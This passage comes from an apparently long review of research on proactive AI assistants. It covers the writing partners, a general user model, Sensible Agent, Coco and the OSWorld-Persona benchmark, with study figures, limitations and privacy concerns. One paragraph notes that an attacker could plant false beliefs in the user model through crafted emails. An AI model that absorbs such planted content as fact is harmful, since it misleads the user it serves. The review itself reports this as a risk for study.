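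A pause in typing, the end of a sentence or a text selection could prompt an offer. A language model then received the writer's goal, the draft and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, and chose up to two partners whose conditions fitted. A small tag with the partner's name appeared beside the draft and faded after 15 seconds. If the writer clicked on it, they saw a suggestion and could ask the partner to edit the text.

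Over 66 writing sessions, 1,100 tags appeared, or about one a minute.

| Event before the offer | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Led to a request for an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 55.9% | 15.3% | 28.8% |
| Text selected | 145 | 35.2% | 10.3% | 54.5% |
| All | 1,100 | 58.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |

Writers were most likely to ignore offers that followed a pause. As in the charity worker's case, a pause does not show whether a writer is stuck, concentrating or rereading. Selecting a passage at least shows which part of the text the writer is thinking about. Participants judged the timing of an offer more by whether it fitted what they were trying to do than by the event that prompted it.

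Participants ignored most offers but still rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for usefulness and 7.9 for timeliness. They could ignore a tag without effort by continuing to type. Users can tolerate many unneeded offers if each one disturbs them this little. But participants who ignored a tag had not read the suggestion behind it, so their choice to ignore the tag doesn't show whether the suggestion was right.

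Each suggestion began with a sentence about what the writer seemed to be doing, such as moving from general principles to concrete examples, followed by a question. One participant said the opening sentence gave them confidence that the rest would be relevant, and another used it to check whether the partner had understood them. A third already knew what they were writing and found it unnecessary.

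The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people wrote better with the partners than without them. All 16 participants already used AI for writing at least weekly. The researchers asked them to keep confidential work out of the editor, which probably excluded much of their most important writing. Satisfaction rose by about a third of a point with each session, but participants may have been getting used to the tool or setting up better partners. They created 54 partners and used 35 of them in only one session, which suggests that instructions written for one task often don't suit the next.

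### Showing the inference and its grounds

The opening sentence of each writing suggestion applied an old idea in brief form. Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that technology cannot sense or even infer some human aspects of a situation, so designers cannot build context-aware systems simply to act on people's behalf. The systems have to defer to their users without getting in the way, which requires intelligibility, meaning that users can understand what the system is doing and why. Bellotti and Edwards thought this mattered most when one part of a system does the sensing and inference and a separate application acts on the result. For example, a calendar program that receives only the conclusion "wants to meet John" cannot show the user what that conclusion was based on.

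*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* describes a system that records its conclusions about the user as short statements in ordinary language. Each statement comes with a confidence score from 1 to 10, an explanation, links to the observations behind it, and an estimate of how soon it will go out of date. The user can edit or delete statements and add new ones.

In one example, the system generates two statements from a wedding invitation on the screen. It rates the first, that the user has an invitation to a friend's wedding, as certain. It gives the second, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, a confidence of only 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nothing on the screen mentions a suit.

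Given the ticket receipt in Google's heavy metal example, such a system might write "likes heavy metal" and link to the receipt. The user could change this to "bought heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday", which replaces the wrong reading with the right one.

The links also let users see how little evidence supports a conclusion. In another example, the system records that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that they sent some to a colleague during a meeting. It gives each statement a confidence of 6, then combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. A user who could see the two observations might think 10 is too high.

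To measure accuracy, the researchers had the system read the last 200 emails of each of 18 people. Each person then judged ten of its statements, along with 20 from two simpler versions. They marked 76% of the full system's statements as correct, including all those with a confidence of 10. The simpler versions did about as well, at 73% and 74%. The full system's Brier score of 0.17 was only slightly better than the roughly 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement 76% confidence.

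Some errors were easy to trace. One participant found statements based on a phishing email. The system had taken the email as a sign of the participant's own interests and given the statements fairly high confidence. Anyone who saw where the statements came from could have deleted them at once. An attacker might plant false statements in the same way, by sending the user carefully written emails.

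In a second trial, the system monitored five people's screens for five days and showed no suggestions on the first day. Participants marked 79% of the sampled statements as correct, but the system's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every statement a 50% probability. An assistant called Gumbo used the statements to offer help. Participants rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About another fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Many of the poorer suggestions were for things the user had already done or was just finishing.

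Some statements Gumbo had recorded about users helped it judge how much to do. For example, it had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so it offered a few ideas for the participant's honeymoon and left the existing plan in place, although it could have written a complete one.

People don't always like seeing what an agent has inferred about them, even when it is correct. The system wrote that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another was struggling to fix bugs. Some participants found such statements entertaining or validating, while one found them judgmental. Another would have hidden all statements about their abilities, true or not, and looked only at the suggestions.

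*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked people about inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories and matched different complaints to different controls. If an inference misrepresents someone, they need a way to correct or withdraw it. If it is accurate but exposes them, they need a way to restrict its use. Before the system uses it for something else, they need a way to approve each recipient and purpose. In the case of the unfinished poster, the link was correct, but the owner needed control over who received it.

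Neither trial of the general user model measured whether users' edits led to better help later. Checking statements also takes time, and few people would read hundreds of them. A builder could show a statement only when the agent is about to act on it, as the writing partners did.

### Making an offer easier to answer

Users are more likely to correct an agent when it takes little effort. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for augmented reality headsets that chooses what to offer and how to ask. It can show an icon, ask a yes-or-no question or list three options, using sound, the display or both. The user can answer with a nod, a hand sign, a look or a single word, so someone holding a dumbbell doesn't have to put it down.

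Ten people from the researchers' organisation tried the assistant in scenes such as choosing from a menu, shopping and exercising. Some scenes were videos and others were physical sets. For comparison, the participants also used a voice assistant that helped only when asked.

| | Sensible Agent | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Overall workload (lower is better) | 20.6 | 43.3 |
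| Time per interaction | 28.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Preference, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

The proactive assistant took longer because it made a suggestion and then waited for the user to confirm or change it. Participants still found it much less demanding, since they didn't have to think of a request and put it into words.

The form of an offer affects how much a user can correct. A yes-or-no question only lets the user reject a wrong guess, while a list lets them choose the right one with a single movement. All ten participants found lists helpful in unfamiliar situations. A list can leave out what the user wants, so it should probably include an option such as "something else". Icons take up the least space, but one participant needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant.

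The assistant can also misread low-effort responses such as gaze. Five participants said that selecting by gaze sometimes interfered with reading, and they looked away from the panel to avoid choosing something by accident. Three wanted a sign that the assistant had registered their answer.

The trial did not test whether the assistant offered help at the right moment, because participants tapped the headset when they were ready and an experimenter then switched the assistant on. The proactive assistant also both spoke first and accepted responses that took less effort, so either difference could explain the lower workload.

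Before the trial, Lee and colleagues asked 40 people how they would like an agent to approach them in different versions of six everyday activities. They counted a person as consistent within an activity if one format, such as a list, suited them in at least 80% of the versions. Only 23 of the 240 combinations of person and activity met that threshold. A single setting chosen in advance would therefore fit most people badly.

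### What a dismissal can mean

An agent can also learn from how users react to its offers, which takes no extra effort from them. But it has to interpret those reactions. If a user dismisses an offer to shortlist hotels for their own trip, for example, the agent still has to work out why.

| What was wrong | What the user might have said | What the agent should change |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "These are for a colleague." | Its guess about whose trip it is |
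| The moment | "I'm on a call. Ask me in an hour." | When it makes the offer |
| The scope | "I'll choose. Just tell me if a price drops." | How much it does |

In all three cases, the user would have welcomed some kind of help, so an agent that records each dismissal as "no help needed" will learn the wrong lesson. The user may also have dismissed the offer without reading it.

What a user does after rejecting an offer can reveal why they rejected it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a diner shakes their head when the assistant offers to recommend dishes, then asks it to translate the menu. At the next such restaurant, the assistant could offer a translation first. Lee and colleagues have not tested this, because their prototype did not keep a history of past interactions. A designer could also replace the single "dismiss" button with three buttons labelled "wrong task", "not now"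 and "too much", though none of these trials tried that.

An agent that learns only from reactions to its offers also tends to become silent. Each dismissal teaches it to make fewer offers, but when it stays silent, it gets no reaction that could teach it that it missed a need. It may eventually stop making offers altogether and so receive no dismissals.

### How Coco learns from silence

Shao and colleagues designed Coco, a proactive desktop assistant, to avoid this. A model called the Observer Agent runs on the user's computer and receives recent screenshots along with mouse and keyboard actions. It writes down what the user has been doing, their likely immediate goal, and its reasons for or against offering help, then decides whether to offer it. If so, a second agent prepares the help.

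Coco stores these notes in memory. It also writes more general statements about the user, using the method of the general user model, and links each to the notes that support it. For its next decision, the Observer Agent receives the latest notes and the most relevant statements.

Coco counts an offer as right if the user engages with it and wrong if they reject it. To find missed needs, the same model later rereads the record for signs that the user could have used help while Coco was silent. These signs include repeating an operation, getting stuck, and turning to a chatbot. The model must cite at least three observations as evidence. It then looks for the earliest moment when the need was apparent and marks Coco's silence at that moment as a mistake.

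Next, the model rewrites the notes from each wrong decision to fit the corrected answer. Coco learns from these examples either by training a small set of additional weights in the model or by adding rules to the model's written instructions.

The search for missed needs can prompt Coco to offer help again, but it relies on guesses, since Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only possible opportunities that the user has not confirmed. Someone who repeats an operation may be practising it, and someone who opens a chatbot may prefer to ask when they are ready. The user's later reactions can correct these guesses, but only after Coco has made an unwanted offer. The same model makes the original decisions and searches the record, so it may misread the same events twice.

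Coco can also learn the wrong lesson from a rejection, because the model is instructed to treat the corrected yes or no as authoritative when it rewrites its notes. If a user rejects the hotel shortlist because the trip is a colleague's, the corrected answer is "no". Coco then learns from this example to stay silent when it sees hotel pages, even though the user might have welcomed help with the colleague's trip. Coco may also store the rewritten goal in its long-term memory.

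### Four users looking at the same work

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, to test Coco without collecting real people's screens. They combined existing recordings of long computer tasks with four invented users, whose preferences determine whether help is right at a given screen. A language model played each user and decided when that person would want help. The researchers kept a decision only if two further runs gave the same answer, and people reviewed the cases where the answer was yes. This produced 3,279 labels.

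The table shows results for Qwen-3.5-9B, the model with the best average after adaptation. The last three columns give its F1 score without adaptation, when told the persona, and after learning rules from the persona's earlier labels.

| Persona | Help wanted in the test | Without adaptation | Told the persona | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands repetitive work to agents | 42% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
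| Delegates whole sub-tasks and reviews the results | 81% | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Prefers guidance and explanation | 4% | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Wants drafts to edit | 13% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On average, the model did better when it learned from examples than when it was given a short description of the persona. With a description, it has to infer what the persona would want on each screen, which the examples show directly. But most of the gain came from the two personas who often wanted help. Adaptation made no difference for the persona who preferred guidance, and the description worked better for the one who wanted drafts.

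The average false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.05 to 0.25. This must be the share of moments without a need at which the agent intervened, because slightly more than half of the adapted agent's interventions were wrong. The same model had a rate of 0.16 when given the persona.

An agent that always offered help would average an F1 score of about 0.44 on this test, mainly because one persona wanted help 81% of the time. Coco's score of 0.48 is only slightly higher, but Coco stayed silent at about three-quarters of the moments when it should have. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 78%, so it had learned more than to speak more often.

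The model's adapted F1 score fell from 0.48 to 0.30 when it answered only yes or no, without first writing notes on the activity and the goal. It fell only to 0.39 when the model wrote notes but received no earlier ones.

All these scores measure agreement with four people as simulated by a language model. These simulated users never reject a good offer because they are in a bad mood, as real users might.

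### A week with ten users

Ten people then used Coco for a week during their normal computer work. To protect the participants' privacy, Shao and colleagues collected only three kinds of event. A thumbs-up counted as a correct intervention. A thumbs-down, or dismissing a suggestion without opening it, counted as a false alarm. A direct request for help while Coco was silent counted as a missed need.

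The average F1 score based on these counts rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, six of the ten users received no suggestion they found helpful, so their scores were zero. All six later received suggestions they rated as helpful.

The rise is encouraging, but the trial had no control group using a version of Coco that did not learn. Some of the improvement may have come from users learning which suggestions were worth opening, or becoming more generous with their ratings.

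The count of missed needs is also too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because people can want help without asking Coco for it. This makes the scores too high and could also make them rise over the week. Suppose that on the first day a user approves ten suggestions, rejects ten and makes 15 requests. The F1 score is 20 / (20 + 10 + 15), or 0.44. If by the end of the week the user has lost the habit of asking and makes only five requests, the score is 20 / (20 + 10 + 5), or 0.57, although Coco's suggestions are no better. A control group would have shown how much scores change for reasons like this.

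Because the participants' records stayed private, the researchers could not examine what Coco had learned about them. They looked instead at the rules it learned during a week on the computer of one of the paper's authors:

- By day 2, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome, and that technical output usually called for silence.
- By day 5, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but stayed silent when they were scrolling through the document to check it.
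- By day 7, it also distinguished between writing something new to fill a gap, where help was welcome, and adding material the user had already verified, which they preferred to do themselves.

The first rule relies on a cue, and the later ones take more account of what the user is doing and why. With the charity worker's unfinished budget section, a rule like the first would make the agent offer help in all three versions. The day 5 rule would prevent that offer when the user was reading through the draft. The day 7 rule might also stop the agent from filling in the finance office's figures once they arrived. But these rules come from one person who helped build the system, and nobody measured whether the later ones worked better.

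The rules are in plain language, so users can read them. Several participants wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and to influence it. Shao and colleagues suggest letting users inspect, correct and delete what the agent has learned. This would combine learning from reactions with the editable statements of the general user model. A user could then remove a bad rule without dismissing a series of bad offers.

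One participant was studying new material when Coco offered to write quiz questions about it. She liked this and used it repeatedly, and over the following days Coco got better at judging when to offer it. She may never have thought of asking for quiz questions before, so part of Coco's success may have been giving her a new way to study. A test of how well Coco inferred her existing goals would have missed this.

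### The privacy cost of closer observation

These agents learn about users by observing them closely. The writing partners recorded keystrokes, Team Agent read chats and documents, and Gumbo and Coco took screenshots. More observation can help an agent rule out a wrong reading of the user's goals, but it also gives the agent more information about the user that it could reveal.

Before storing an observation, the general user model uses what it has learned about the user to estimate whether they would expect it to keep this information. If not, it blocks the observation. In the email trial, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as breaches of their privacy. One participant was surprised that the system had named some of their friends, who had not agreed to take part. In the screen trial, the system saved sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people.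 The participant thought the system should follow stricter standards than their behaviour implied.

People may also become less careful over time. One participant in the screen trial at first worried about what they typed but stopped caring after a day. Another would never have installed the system if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher. All five participants knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would refuse to be observed. Two of the five wanted to keep using the system afterwards.

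Processing data on the user's own computer reduces the privacy risk. Coco's Observer Agent ran on a single consumer graphics card, and the screenshots stayed on the machine. But the agent that prepares the help currently uses larger models in the cloud, so some information about the user can still leave the machine.

Local processing may not make people feel less watched. Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems already did. Participants became uneasy because the agent spoke up in their conversations and commented on their tone. One felt they had to be positive all the time, and others moved hiring discussions and candid talk to chats without the agent. Those conversations might have helped it understand the team's goals.
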